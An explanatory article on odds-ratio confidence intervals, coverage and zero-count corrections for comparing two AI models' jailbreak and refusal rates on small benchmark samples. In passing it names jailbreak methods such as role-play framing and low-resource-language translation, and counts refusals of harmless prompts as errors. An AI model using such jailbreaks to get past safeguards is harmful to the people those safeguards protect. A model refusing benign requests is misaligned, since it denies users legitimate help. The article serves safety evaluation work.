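# Odds-ratio confidence intervals for comparing two AI models' jailbreak or refusal rates on small samples

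## Comparing two models by odds, and what coverage means

An odds ratio compares how often something happens in two groups, and a confidence interval puts a range around that ratio to allow for chance. Medical statisticians use the two together to compare, for example, deaths under two treatments. AI safety testers can use them to assess whether one language model answers harmful requests more often than another. Their tests tend to be small and to produce few harmful answers. The usual interval formulas rely on large-sample approximations, so with such low counts it is worth checking how often the intervals contain the true value.

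### What jailbreak and refusal tests count

AI companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past that training, for instance by framing the request as role-play. In a jailbreak test, testers send a model jailbreak prompts and count the ones it answers. The share it answers is the attack success rate. In a refusal test, they count refusals. On harmful prompts, the refusal rate is one minus the attack success rate, but testers also count refusals of harmless prompts on touchy subjects, where refusing is a mistake. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides prompts for both tests, with 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and the matching benign request asks for a description of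 businesses that have misused donations.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, note that some studies count a success whenever the model does not openly refuse, others when it makes a real attempt to respond, and others only when the response does what the prompt asked for. This choice can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested one attack, translation into little-used languages, on 50 requests and three models. The attack had 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%) when they checked only for stock refusal phrases, but 4 (2.7%) when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. They also count requests rather than responses, so a request with several attempts is one success if any attempt gets through. A request with a 1% chance per attempt then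 has about a 60% chance of success in 90 independent attempts. Even the simplest case, with one response per prompt and a yes-or-no verdict, raises statistical problems.

Good prompts take a lot of work to write and check, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised evaluations often have only tens to hundreds of items per task. Recent models also refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, which pushes jailbreak rates towards 0% and refusal rates towards 100%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts about elections, against 100% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, a difference of one prompt. In an outside test that Anthropic describes, an automated attacker tried to get useful information out of Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 queries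 with both good and bad uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful queries and two of the others.

Breaking results down by topic makes the counts even smaller. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. For undisguised prompts about violent crimes, the unsafe rate across all eight models was 1.56%. That matches three unsafe answers out of 192, so at least five of the eight models would have had none.

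### Two models and 100 prompts

Take an invented test in which models A and B each get the same 100 harmful prompts. A answers 8 of them and B answers 2. Written as two separate rates, the result looks like this:

| | Answers | Refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Model B | 2 | 98 | 100 |

Because both models saw the same prompts, the testers know more than that. They know which prompts each model answered, and can sort the 100 prompts by what the two models did:

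| | B answers | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| A refuses | 1 | 91 | 92 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The row and column totals of the paired table are the entries of the first table. The paired table can't be reconstructed from the first one, because 8 answers from A and 2 from B are equally consistent with 0, 1 or 2 prompts that both models answer. The prompts on which the models' outcomes differ are called discordant. Here, there are 7 that only A answers and 1 that only B answers.

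### Difference, ratio of rates, odds ratio

The most direct comparison subtracts the rates: 8% minus 2% is 6 percentage points. Dividing them gives a ratio of 4. The odds ratio divides odds instead of rates. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens over the chance that it does not. A's odds of answering are 8/92, or 0.087, and B's are 2/98, or 0.020, so

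$$\widehat{OR}=\frac{8/92}{2/98}=\frac{8\times 98}{92\times 2}=4.26.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that the models answer equally often.

When both rates are low, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates, as 4.26 is to 4, because dividing the rates by 0.92 and 0.98 changes them little. The two diverge as the rates rise. Rates of 80% and 20% also have a ratio of 4, but their odds ratio is 16. Rates of 56% and 50% differ by the same 6 points as in the example, but their odds ratio is only 1.27. OpenAI's *path to astra* compares two of the company's models on jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, a difference of 32.5 points and an odds ratio of about 7.5. Astra therefore refuses 1.55 times as often as Sol, and reading the odds ratio as "seven and a half times as often" would be a large mistake.

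In exchange, the odds ratio gives the same comparison whichever outcome the testers count. In the invented test, it is 4.26 for answering and the reciprocal, 1/4.26, for refusing. Ratios of rates lack this property. A answers 4 times as often as B but refuses 0.94 times as often, and a reader shown only the refusal ratio would think the models nearly alike.

All three figures are estimates from 100 prompts, and the odds ratio and the ratio of rates are the least stable at low counts. If B had answered one prompt fewer, the odds ratio would be 8.61; with one more, it would be 2.81. Either change would move the difference by only one percentage point. If B had answered none, calculating the odds ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

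### Intervals and how often they contain the truth

Suppose each model has a true rate, $p_A$ or $p_B$, which is the share of prompts it would answer if testers had an endless supply of this kind. These two rates determine the true odds ratio. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the observed counts by a fixed rule, and the 95% describes the rule. If testers repeatedly drew new prompts and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true odds ratio. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have. That claim describes a Bayesian credible interval, which requires a prior.

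Coverage is the probability, over repeated data sets, that the interval contains the true value. The nominal level is the coverage the interval should have, usually 95%. A method is conservative if its coverage is above the nominal level and liberal if it is below.

Nobody needs to guess at coverage, or even simulate it, because the number of possible results is finite. With 100 prompts per model there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs of counts. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, give the calculation. Let $x$ be the number of prompts that A answers out of $n_A$, and $y$ the number that B answers out of $n_B$. Then

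$$C(p_A,p_B)=\sum_{x=0}^{n_A}\sum_{y=0}^{n_B} f(x,y)\,I(x,y),$$

where $I(x,y)$ is 1 if the interval for that table contains the true odds ratio and 0 if it does not, and $f(x,y)$ is the probability of the table:

$$f(x,y)=\binom{n_A}{x}p_A^{x}(1-p_A)^{n_A-x}\binom{n_B}{y}p_B^{y}(1-p_B)^{n_B-y}.$$

For a given pair of true rates, coverage is the total probability of all possible tables whose interval contains the true odds ratio.

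Two prompts per model make a case small enough to do by hand. Let the true rates be 80% for A and 20% for B, so that the true odds ratio is 16. There are nine possible tables, with these probabilities:

| | B answers 0 | B answers 1 | B answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0128 | 0.0016 |
| A answers 1 | 0.2048 | 0.1024 | 0.0128 |
| A answers 2 | 0.4096 | 0.2048 | 0.0256 |

This example uses the Woolf formula, a standard one for the odds ratio, at a nominal level of 80%. (At 95% the intervals are so wide with two prompts that almost nothing falls outside them.) Only the middle table, where each model answers one prompt and refuses one, has no zero count, and its interval runs from 0.08 to 13.0. The other eight tables each contain a zero, so the formula can't compute their limits. Fagerland and colleagues treat such an interval as the entire range of possible values, which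 always contains the true value. Only the middle table's interval therefore misses the true odds ratio of 16. That table has probability 0.1024, so coverage is 1 − 0.1024, or 89.8%. The method is conservative here mostly because it so often can't compute limits.

That convention still matters at realistic sample sizes. A model with a true rate of 2% answers none of 100 independent prompts in about 13% of tests, so about 13 percentage points of any coverage figure at that rate depend on how the analyst handles zeros.

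### Why coverage is never exactly 95%

If the true rates in the small case are instead 75% and 25%, the true odds ratio is 9, the middle interval contains it, and coverage is 100%. Once the true odds ratio exceeds 13.0, the upper end of that interval, the middle table's probability no longer counts toward coverage. For rates symmetric around 50%, coverage then drops from 100% to 88.4%. No pair of true rates gives lower coverage, so coverage never falls to the nominal 80%.

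Coverage behaves the same way in larger tests, but in smaller steps. Each possible table has one interval, so coverage jumps whenever the true value crosses an endpoint and drifts between jumps, passing through 95% at times but never staying there. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives examples for a single rate and its textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 trials, coverage is 0.952 at a true rate of 0.106 and 0.911 at 0.107. It drops because the interval for a count of 6, which occurs about 4% of the time, ends at 0.1065 and so misses a true rate of 0.107. More data can even make coverage worse. At a true rate of 0.005, it is 0.945 with 591 trials but 0.792 with 592, where the interval for a count of 1 ends just below the true rate. These figures apply to the interval for one rate, not to the odds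 ratio, but coverage jumps with any interval for counts unless the analyst adds a random draw to the procedure, which hardly anyone would accept in a safety report.

Coverage varies with the true rates, so any single figure for a method has to be a summary. Average coverage is the mean over some range of true rates, and minimum coverage is the lowest value in that range. For a nominal 99% interval with 20 trials, Brown and colleagues find an average of only 0.883. The minimum is far lower, because coverage approaches zero as the true rate does. When the true rate is close to zero, the count is almost always 0, and the interval for a count of 0 has no width. Schilling and Doi, in *A Coverage Probability Approach to Finding an Optimal Binomial Confidence Procedure*, trace much of the long disagreement over intervals for a single rate to the choice between these summaries. Some statisticians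 require that coverage never fall below the nominal level, while others ask only that it come close.

They also disagree about whether too much coverage is a fault. Fagerland and colleagues want coverage near the nominal level, and prefer the shorter interval when two methods cover about equally well. Schilling and Doi welcome extra coverage as long as the intervals get no longer on average, since many users treat an interval as a near guarantee. For someone comparing models that answer 2% and 8% of harmful prompts, coverage at low rates like these is more relevant than average coverage over all possible rates or a minimum that occurs at a pair of rates far from these.

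### Two independence assumptions

The expression for $f(x,y)$ multiplies one binomial probability by another, and so do the derivations behind the standard intervals. That is correct only if the two models' samples are separate, meaning that A's results carry no information about B's. Two groups of patients in a trial meet this condition, but two models given the same prompts generally do not. Shared prompts are normal in this field. Maple and colleagues gave all eight models the same 264 prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues gave all three of theirs the same 50. In the invented test, the number of prompts that both models answer would average 100 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.16 if their answers were unrelated, and the actual number is 1. One prompt is weak evidence, but a prompt that gets past one model may well be more likely to get past another. Bowyer and colleagues give different formulas for separate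 and paired samples, and with odds ratios the pairing also affects which quantity one is estimating.

The binomial probabilities require the prompts to be independent, so that knowing a model's answer to one doesn't help predict its answer to another. Clustered prompts violate this assumption. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions on one passage, where a hard passage lowers the scores on all its questions. Safety tests can also contain clusters. Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding prompts ten times, and in another test built 160 conversations from 16 scenarios. Ten runs of one prompt tend to give similar results, so 610 such results usually hold less information than results from 610 unrelated prompts, and an interval calculated as if they were independent will usually be too narrow.

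## How the Wald and logit intervals are built

The standard interval for an odds ratio comes from a 1955 paper by B. Woolf on blood groups and disease. It is a Wald interval, meaning an estimate plus or minus a normal quantile (1.96 for 95%) times a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one test to the next. Woolf's estimate is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of prompts that model A answers and refuses, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for model B. The interval for the log odds ratio is

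$$\ln\frac{ad}{bc}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d},$$

and exponentiating its two ends gives the interval for the odds ratio itself.

### Deriving the Woolf interval

The odds ratio makes a poor centre for a symmetric interval. If B answers more often than A, it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and if A answers more often, it can be anything from 1 to infinity. Estimates of it are therefore skewed, with a long tail on the high side. Taking logs evens this out. An odds ratio of 4.26 becomes 1.449, its reciprocal becomes −1.449, and an odds ratio of 1 becomes 0. Logs also turn the ratio into a difference:

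$$\ln\widehat{OR}=\ln\frac ab-\ln\frac cd.$$

Statisticians call the log of an odds a logit, hence the name "logit interval".

The standard error comes from the delta method. As Xu and Long (2005) describe it, the method replaces a complicated function with a linear approximation and then finds the variance of that. Start with model A alone, with $n$ prompts and a true rate of $p$. Its observed rate $\hat p=a/n$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The slope of the logit at $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, so a small error in the rate becomes an error $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as large in the logit. Variances scale with the square of the slope:

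$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)\approx\frac{1}{[p(1-p)]^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1}{np(1-p)}=\frac{1}{np}+\frac{1}{n(1-p)}.$$

The two denominators are the expected numbers of answers and refusals. The true rate is unknown, so the formula uses the observed counts, which gives $1/a+1/b$. The same steps for B give $1/c+1/d$. When the two samples are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, and the square root of that sum is the standard error in Woolf's formula.

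In the invented test, A answers 8 of 100 prompts and B answers 2 of 100. This calculation ignores, for now, that both models received the same prompts. The variance of the log odds ratio is 1/8 + 1/92 + 1/2 + 1/98 = 0.646, so the standard error is 0.804. The log interval is 1.449 ± 1.575, or −0.126 to 3.025. Exponentiating the ends gives 0.88 to 20.6. This step does not change the coverage, because the log interval contains the true log odds ratio exactly when the exponentiated interval contains the true odds ratio. The limits are the estimated odds ratio divided by 4.83 and multiplied by 4.83, so the upper limit is much further from the estimate. Since the interval includes 1, the test results are compatible with the two models answering equally often.

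The linear approximation is inaccurate for counts as small as B's. Under it, one answer more or fewer changes B's logit by 0.51. In fact, one more answer would raise the logit by 0.42, one fewer would lower it by 0.70, and two fewer would make it minus infinity. The approximation is closer for A, which has 8 answers. It gives a change of 0.136, while the actual changes are 0.129 up and 0.144 down. *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples* (Agresti, 1999) quotes Woolf's warning that the formulas "cease to be applicable if any of the observed frequencies is small".

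### The smallest count sets the width

Each count enters the variance as its reciprocal, so the smallest counts contribute the most. In the invented test, B's 2 answers contribute 77% of the variance, A's 8 answers contribute 19%, and the 190 refusals together contribute 3%. If B had refused 998 prompts instead of 98, the standard error would have dropped only from 0.804 to 0.798.

The smallest count also limits how narrow the interval can be. If that count is $m$, the standard error is more than $1/\sqrt m$, so the upper limit is more than $e^{3.92/\sqrt m}$ times the lower one. That factor is 50 when $m$ is 1, 16 when $m$ is 2, and 5.8 when $m$ is 5. Adding prompts that both models refuse barely narrows the interval, so testers need prompts that at least one model answers.

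A single answer from B can move the limits a long way:

| B's answers out of 100 (A answers 8) | Odds ratio | Standard error of its log | Woolf interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.61 | 1.07 | 1.06 to 70.2 |
| 2 | 4.26 | 0.80 | 0.88 to 20.6 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.72 to 10.9 |

If B had given one fewer answer, the interval would exclude 1, and many readers would take that as proof that the models differ. A grader's verdict on one borderline response could make that difference.

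### Three intervals called "Wald"

The word "Wald" describes a recipe, and analysts apply it to at least three quantities. When Fagerland and colleagues write of the Wald interval, they mean the one for the difference of two rates:

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

The recipe also works directly on the odds ratio. By the delta method again, the standard error of the odds ratio is the odds ratio times the standard error of its log, here 4.26 × 0.804 = 3.42. The third version is Woolf's. All three come from the same table of counts:

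| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of rates | 6 points | 3.05 points | 0.02 to 11.98 points |
| Odds ratio, symmetric interval | 4.26 | 3.42 | −2.45 to 10.97 |
| Log odds ratio, ends exponentiated | 1.449 | 0.804 | 0.88 to 20.6 |

The first interval barely excludes "no difference" and the third includes it, so a tester who reports only "the Wald interval" could mean either result. The first result deserves little trust because the limit is only 0.02 points from zero, and Fagerland and colleagues find this interval liberal in small samples, especially at rates below 5%.

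The second interval includes negative odds ratios, which are impossible. Sribney and Wiggins, in *Standard errors, confidence intervals, and significance tests*, explain why the statistics package Stata avoids it. The two intervals agree in very large samples, and theory gives no reason to prefer either. In real samples it is better to build the interval on the log scale, where the estimate is closer to normal, and then exponentiate its limits. Stata prints the standard error of the odds ratio itself next to this log-scale interval, so checking the interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 of those standard errors will give different limits, although neither calculation contains an error.

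### When one model answers nothing

Suppose A answers 5 of 50 harmful prompts and B answers none of 50. The estimated odds ratio is $5\times50/(45\times0)$, which is infinite, and the standard error includes 1/0, so Woolf's interval is undefined.

The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to all four counts before computing anything. This is the Gart interval, also called the Haldane-Anscombe correction:

$$\ln\frac{(a+\tfrac12)(d+\tfrac12)}{(b+\tfrac12)(c+\tfrac12)}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+\frac12}+\frac{1}{b+\frac12}+\frac{1}{c+\frac12}+\frac{1}{d+\frac12}}.$$

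The counts become 5.5, 45.5, 0.5 and 50.5. The estimated odds ratio is then 12.2, the standard error of its log is 1.49, and the interval runs from 0.66 to 227.

Adding one half minimises the bias of the log odds ratio (its average error over repeated tests), according to a result cited in MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a guide from a Cambridge research unit. This justifies the choice of one half for the estimate, but Agresti points out that an estimate with little bias is not necessarily a good midpoint for a confidence interval.

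The upper limit of 227 is hard to defend. Suppose A's true rate is 10% and B's is 0.01%, which makes the true odds ratio about 1,100. On a test of 50 prompts, A would be expected to answer 5, and B would answer none in 99.5% of tests. The data therefore fit an odds ratio of 1,100 very well, and they fit an odds ratio of a million just as well, but the Gart interval excludes both. Fagerland and colleagues note that in such cases the interval even excludes the estimate from the raw counts, which is infinite.

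The lower limit also depends little on the data. Of the variance of 2.22, 2 comes from the 0.5 that the analyst added to the empty cell. The effect of the added 0.5 is even clearer when neither model answers any of its 50 prompts. The Gart interval then runs from 0.02 to 51, although data consisting entirely of refusals provide no information about the odds ratio.

### Smoothing toward independence

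Adding 0.5 to every cell amounts to giving each model one more prompt and counting it as half answered and half refused. This pulls both rates toward 50%, an odd target for models that refuse nearly everything. Agresti proposes pulling them toward each other instead. The addition to each cell is

$$2\times\frac{\text{row total}\times\text{column total}}{n^2},$$

where $n$ is now the number of results in the whole table. The four additions still sum to 2, but they have the proportions the table would have if both models answered at the same rate. This is the independence-smoothed interval.

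In the example with the empty cell, the two models together answer 5 of 100 prompts. The addition is 2 × 50 × 5/100² = 0.05 for each answer cell and 2 × 50 × 95/100² = 0.95 for each refusal cell. This amounts to one extra prompt per model, counted as 5% answered and 95% refused to match the pooled rates. With samples of equal size and a pooled rate of 50%, every addition would be 0.5, as in Gart's formula.

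Agresti's second change is to leave the interval unbounded on any side where the data don't provide a limit. The upper limit is infinity if $b$ or $c$ is zero, and the lower limit is 0 if $a$ or $d$ is zero. When neither model answers anything, both rules apply and the interval runs from 0 to infinity. This change is easy to miss because Fagerland and colleagues give the smoothed formula without it.

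The table below shows the three formulas. Its last column uses data from a real trial that Fagerland and colleagues give as an example. In that trial, 7 of 34 children with cardiac arrest survived for 24 hours after a standard dose of epinephrine, and 1 of 34 did after a high dose.

| | 8 of 100 against 2 of 100 | 5 of 50 against 0 of 50 | 7 of 34 against 1 of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolf | 0.88 to 20.6 | undefined | 0.99 to 74 |
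| Gart | 0.86 to 15.3 | 0.66 to 227 | 0.98 to 38 |
| Independence-smoothed | 0.88 to 19.9 | 0.017 to infinity | 0.99 to 60 |

When no cell is empty, the intervals have similar lower limits but quite different upper limits. Gart's upper limit is always the lowest, because adding 0.5 to a count of 1 or 2 is a large change.

In the middle column, Agresti's smoothed interval repairs the upper limit but has a lower limit of 0.017. Taken at face value, this means the test can't rule out that B's odds of answering are 60 times A's, even though A gave all five of the harmful answers. The lower limit is so low because Agresti's method adds only 0.05 to the empty cell, which contributes 1/0.05 = 20 to the variance, compared with 2 in Gart's formula. Agresti recommends the smoothed interval over Gart's, largely because of coverage calculations for pairs of rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Only about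 one such pair in 200 has an average rate of 5% or less. Safety tests often have rates this low, and when they also have an empty cell, the smoothed interval is barely more informative than Woolf's, which is undefined.

### What software returns by default

Two widely used Python libraries give different intervals for the same table. SciPy's odds-ratio function defaults to a "conditional" estimate, which usually differs slightly from $ad/bc$, and pairs it with the exact conditional interval. To get Woolf's interval from SciPy, the user must request the "sample" odds ratio. SciPy then computes the standard error from the usual sum of reciprocals, with no correction for zeros.

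By default, statsmodels computes Woolf's interval, with a correction if the table contains a zero. According to the documentation, the correction adds 0.5 to all cells, which would make the interval Gart's. The source code instead replaces only the zeros with 0.5. For 5 of 50 against 0 of 50, this gives 0.59 to 209, whereas adding 0.5 to all cells would give 0.66 to 227. The difference is small compared with the width of either interval, but it will confuse anyone who tries to reproduce a published figure by hand.

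In the statistics language R, the interval depends on the function. The built-in fisher.test gives a conditional estimate and interval, according to R Documentation's *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*. OddsRatio, in the DescTools package, defaults to "wald", meaning Woolf's method. This is the default because it is the most common method, "not because it is the best", according to R Documentation's *Odds Ratio Estimation and Confidence Intervals*. OddsRatio returns an interval only if the user sets a confidence level, and it adds 0.5 when the table contains zeros. The oddsratio function in the epitools package defaults to a mid-P interval, according to R Documentation's *Odds ratio estimation and confidence intervals*. Another function, *ci.oddsratio*, adds 0.5 to every cell whether or not there is a zero, so it gives Gart's 0.86 to 15.3 for the invented test.

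The commercial package SAS has the clearest labels. Its documentation, *The FREQ Procedure*, uses "Wald" for Woolf's limits for the odds ratio and "Wald modified" for Gart's, which add 0.5 to all four cells. SAS doesn't compute the Wald limits if any cell is zero.

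## How often the logit intervals contain the true odds ratio

Exact calculations mostly show that the logit intervals cover too much in small samples, though textbooks long taught the opposite. Woolf's 95% interval usually contains the true odds ratio somewhat more than 95% of the time, and so does Gart's unless the true odds ratio is large. Both have exceptions, and the most important one for safety testers occurs when one model answers occasionally and the other almost never does.

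### Where the undercoverage claim came from

Woolf warned in 1955 that the formulas stop working when a count is small, but he didn't say in which direction they err. Agresti traces the claim that the logit interval is much too narrow to a 1972 paper by Gart and Thomas. (Gart's own interval is the one that adds 0.5 to every cell.) Breslow and Day repeated that logit limits are "generally too narrow", especially in small samples, in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, a chapter of their 1980 textbook on cancer research. In other textbooks, this became the claim that coverage is too low. Agresti's list of those textbooks includes Fleiss's from 1981 and his own from 1990.

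Agresti says that Gart and Thomas compared the logit interval's width with that of the exact conditional interval, rather than comparing its coverage with 95%. The exact interval's coverage is at least 95% for every pair of true rates and, because counts are whole numbers, must be above 95% for most pairs. Another interval can therefore be much narrower and still cover 95%. With 10 subjects per group and true rates of 40% and 10%, the average width on the odds-ratio scale is 251 for the exact interval, 60 for Woolf's and 32 for Gart's. Woolf's interval still covers the true odds ratio 97.5% of the time, and Gart's 97.3%.

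Breslow and Day use nearly the same standard in their worked example, which relates alcohol to oesophageal cancer in 975 people. The logit limits are 4.00 and 7.95, while Cornfield's limits, which approximate the exact ones, are 3.94 and 8.07. Breslow and Day describe the logit limits as too narrow "in comparison with Cornfield's limits", though the logit interval is only about 4% narrower on the log scale. Lui and Lin (2003), in *A Revisit on Comparing the Asymptotic Interval Estimators of Odds Ratio*, later found that Cornfield's limits, in the usual version with a continuity correction, are themselves too conservative. They add that published recommendations of this version were based on coverage alone, without regard to width.

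### Agresti's 10,000 pairs of rates

To measure coverage, Agresti drew 10,000 pairs of true rates, each rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and calculated the exact coverage of the nominal 95% intervals for every pair. When a 2×2 table had an empty cell, Agresti treated Woolf's interval as the whole range of possible values. Agresti did this for several combinations of group sizes, including one in which both sizes varied randomly between 5 and 50. In the table, "odds ratio below 5" means that the odds ratio and its reciprocal are both below 5.

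| Group sizes | Interval | Mean coverage | Lowest, odds ratio below 5 | Lowest, odds ratio below 20 | Lowest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Woolf | 97.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 and 10 | Gart | 95.6% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 0% |
| 20 and 20 | Woolf | 96.9% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.0% |
| 20 and 20 | Gart | 95.4% | 94.4% | 89.1% | 0% |
| 30 and 10 | Woolf | 97.3% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
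| 30 and 10 | Gart | 95.4% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Random, 5 to 50 | Woolf | 96.9% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Random, 5 to 50 | Gart | 95.4% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 0% |

Woolf's interval is conservative on average at every sample size, and its coverage never falls far below 95%. Gart's average coverage is closer to 95%, but only because pairs with too much coverage offset pairs with too little. With 10 per group, Gart's coverage differs from 95% by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 for Woolf's. Gart's also drops below 92% for 7.7% of the pairs, whereas Woolf's never does.

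These averages depend on how Agresti drew the rates. They were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two rates in a pair often lie far apart, and 23% of the pairs have an odds ratio (or reciprocal) of 20 or more. Few pairs have two low rates, as most safety tests do. Agresti also gives results for chosen pairs, and among these the intervals are most conservative when both rates are low. With 10 per group, the Woolf interval contains the true odds ratio 96.1% of the time when both rates are 50%, 99.6% when both are 20%, and 99.99% when both are 10%. With 20 per group and rates of 10% and 5%, the Woolf interval contains it 99.5% of the time and the Gart interval 99.3%.

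Fagerland and colleagues made their own exact calculations and agree with most of this. They find that all the logit intervals are conservative when the rates are low or high, though Gart's is slightly less so in small samples, and that Gart's coverage can fall below the nominal level once the odds ratio reaches about 8. The independence-smoothed interval does well in nearly all their cases, and Woolf's is a little more conservative.

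Fagerland and colleagues report that unequal group sizes hardly matter, but in Agresti's calculations with groups of 30 and 10, Gart's coverage falls to 90.9% even for odds ratios below 5. The results probably differ because the example that Fagerland and colleagues give is less unequal, with groups of 40 and 20. When Agresti looked only at cases where the odds ratio was below 5 and neither group was more than twice the size of the other, Gart's lowest coverage was 94.7%. Two models tested on the same prompts have equal sample sizes, but imbalance becomes a concern when a tester compares a new result with a published one from a test with more or fewer prompts.

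### Coverage at 8% and 2%

These sample sizes are all below 100, so the invented test needs its own calculation. Suppose the true rates are 8% and 2%, which gives a true odds ratio of 4.26, and each model gets a separate set of 100 prompts. Exact calculation gives coverage of 96.9% for both Woolf's interval and Gart's, so both are mildly conservative. Gart's is narrower, which fits Lui and Lin's conclusion that it is probably the best of the four intervals they compared when each group has about 100 members. With 20 or 30 per group and a baseline rate near 10% or 90%, they prefer Cornfield's interval without the continuity correction.

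### Misses mostly understate the gap

Ideally, a 95% interval lies entirely below the true value in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in another 2.5%. When the logit intervals miss, they mostly understate the difference between the groups, meaning that they lie too close to an odds ratio of 1. For the eight pairs of unequal rates that Agresti examined with 10 per group, Woolf's interval understated the difference in 1.3% of samples on average and overstated it in 0.2%. Gart's understated it in 1.8% and overstated it in 0.1%. With group sizes drawn at random between 5 and 50, the figures were 2.3% and 0.8% for Woolf, and 3.9% and 0.7% for Gart.

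This happens because the estimate and its standard error are linked. Take true rates of 8% and 2% again, and suppose that by chance A answers 16 prompts and B answers 1. The estimated odds ratio is 18.9, more than four times the true value of 4.26. But B's count of 1, which pushed up the estimate, also makes the interval very wide, from 2.4 to 145, so it still contains the true value. Now suppose that A answers 8 and B answers 6. The estimate is 1.36, about a third of the true value. Because neither count is very small, the interval is much narrower, from 0.45 to 4.08, and does not contain the true value.

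For these rates and 100 prompts per model, Woolf's interval misses the true odds ratio in 3.1% of tests, almost always because its upper limit is too low. The interval as a whole is conservative, but its upper limit is too low slightly more often than the intended 2.5%. A tester who reads the upper limit as the worst plausible increase in jailbreak odds therefore has a little less protection than the 96.9% coverage suggests. The lower limit is almost never too high, so if the interval lies wholly above 1, the evidence that A answers more often is stronger than the nominal level implies, again assuming separate and independent prompts.

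### Why Gart's interval fails at extreme odds ratios

Gart's lowest coverage in the table is 0% at every sample size, and Agresti shows that this is unavoidable. For any given number of prompts, there are finitely many possible tables, and adding 0.5 to each cell gives every one of them a finite upper limit. One of those limits must be the highest. It belongs to the table in which A answers everything and B answers nothing, and with 10 prompts per model it is

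$$\left(\frac{10.5}{0.5}\right)^{2}\exp\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{10.5}+\frac{2}{0.5}}\right)\approx 24{,}000.$$

No possible result gives an interval that contains a true odds ratio higher than that. With 100 prompts per model, the limit rises to about 2 million. The same argument applies when any fixed positive number is added to the cells.

A safety tester with 10 prompts is unlikely to meet a true odds ratio of 24,000, but Fagerland and colleagues warn that the coverage of Gart's interval can be very low once the log odds ratio exceeds 4, which is an odds ratio of about 55. Safety tests can easily exceed that. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on one model and 5% of the time on another, the odds ratio is 171.

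For those two rates, though, Gart's interval works well. Exact calculation gives coverage of 95.1% with 10 prompts per model, 94.5% with 20 and 95.6% with 100. The size of the odds ratio is thus a poor guide to when the interval fails, which depends instead on how close the lower rate is to zero (or the higher one to 100%), relative to the number of prompts.

The reason is visible in the formula. Suppose B answers none of its $n$ prompts. Gart's method treats this as half an answer, with a variance of about 2 on the log scale. Even if A's rate were known perfectly, the lowest expected number of answers from B that the interval would allow is about

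$$0.5\times e^{-1.96\sqrt2}\approx 0.03.$$

If B's expected number of answers in $n$ prompts is below about 0.03, B will almost always answer none of them, and the interval will almost always exclude the true odds ratio. This threshold corresponds to a true rate of about 0.3% with 10 prompts, 0.03% with 100 and 0.003% with 1,000, all far below 5%.

A few hundred prompts per model are too few for Gart's interval when one model gives in only once in 10,000 attempts. If A's true rate is 10% and B's is 0.01%, the odds ratio is 1,111. With 100 prompts per model, the typical result is 10 answers from A and none from B, which gives an upper limit of only 404, and coverage is practically zero. Coverage rises to about 51% with 300 prompts per model and about 95% with 500. The interval fails by making B look less robust than it is.

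Agresti therefore considers Gart's interval adequate only when the odds ratio is below about 5 and the groups are not highly unequal. A tester who expects one model to refuse almost everything can't count on the odds ratio being that small.

### Counting an undefined interval as a success

Woolf's interval avoids this collapse because Agresti and Fagerland et al. both follow the convention of counting an undefined interval as containing the true odds ratio. At low rates, much of its coverage comes from tables with an empty cell, where the interval is undefined.

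The table below separates them out. The "no empty cell" column gives coverage among only those tests in which the Woolf formula works.

| True rates | Prompts per model | True odds ratio | Tests with an empty cell | Woolf, all tests | Woolf, no empty cell | Gart, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 10 | 9 | 35% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
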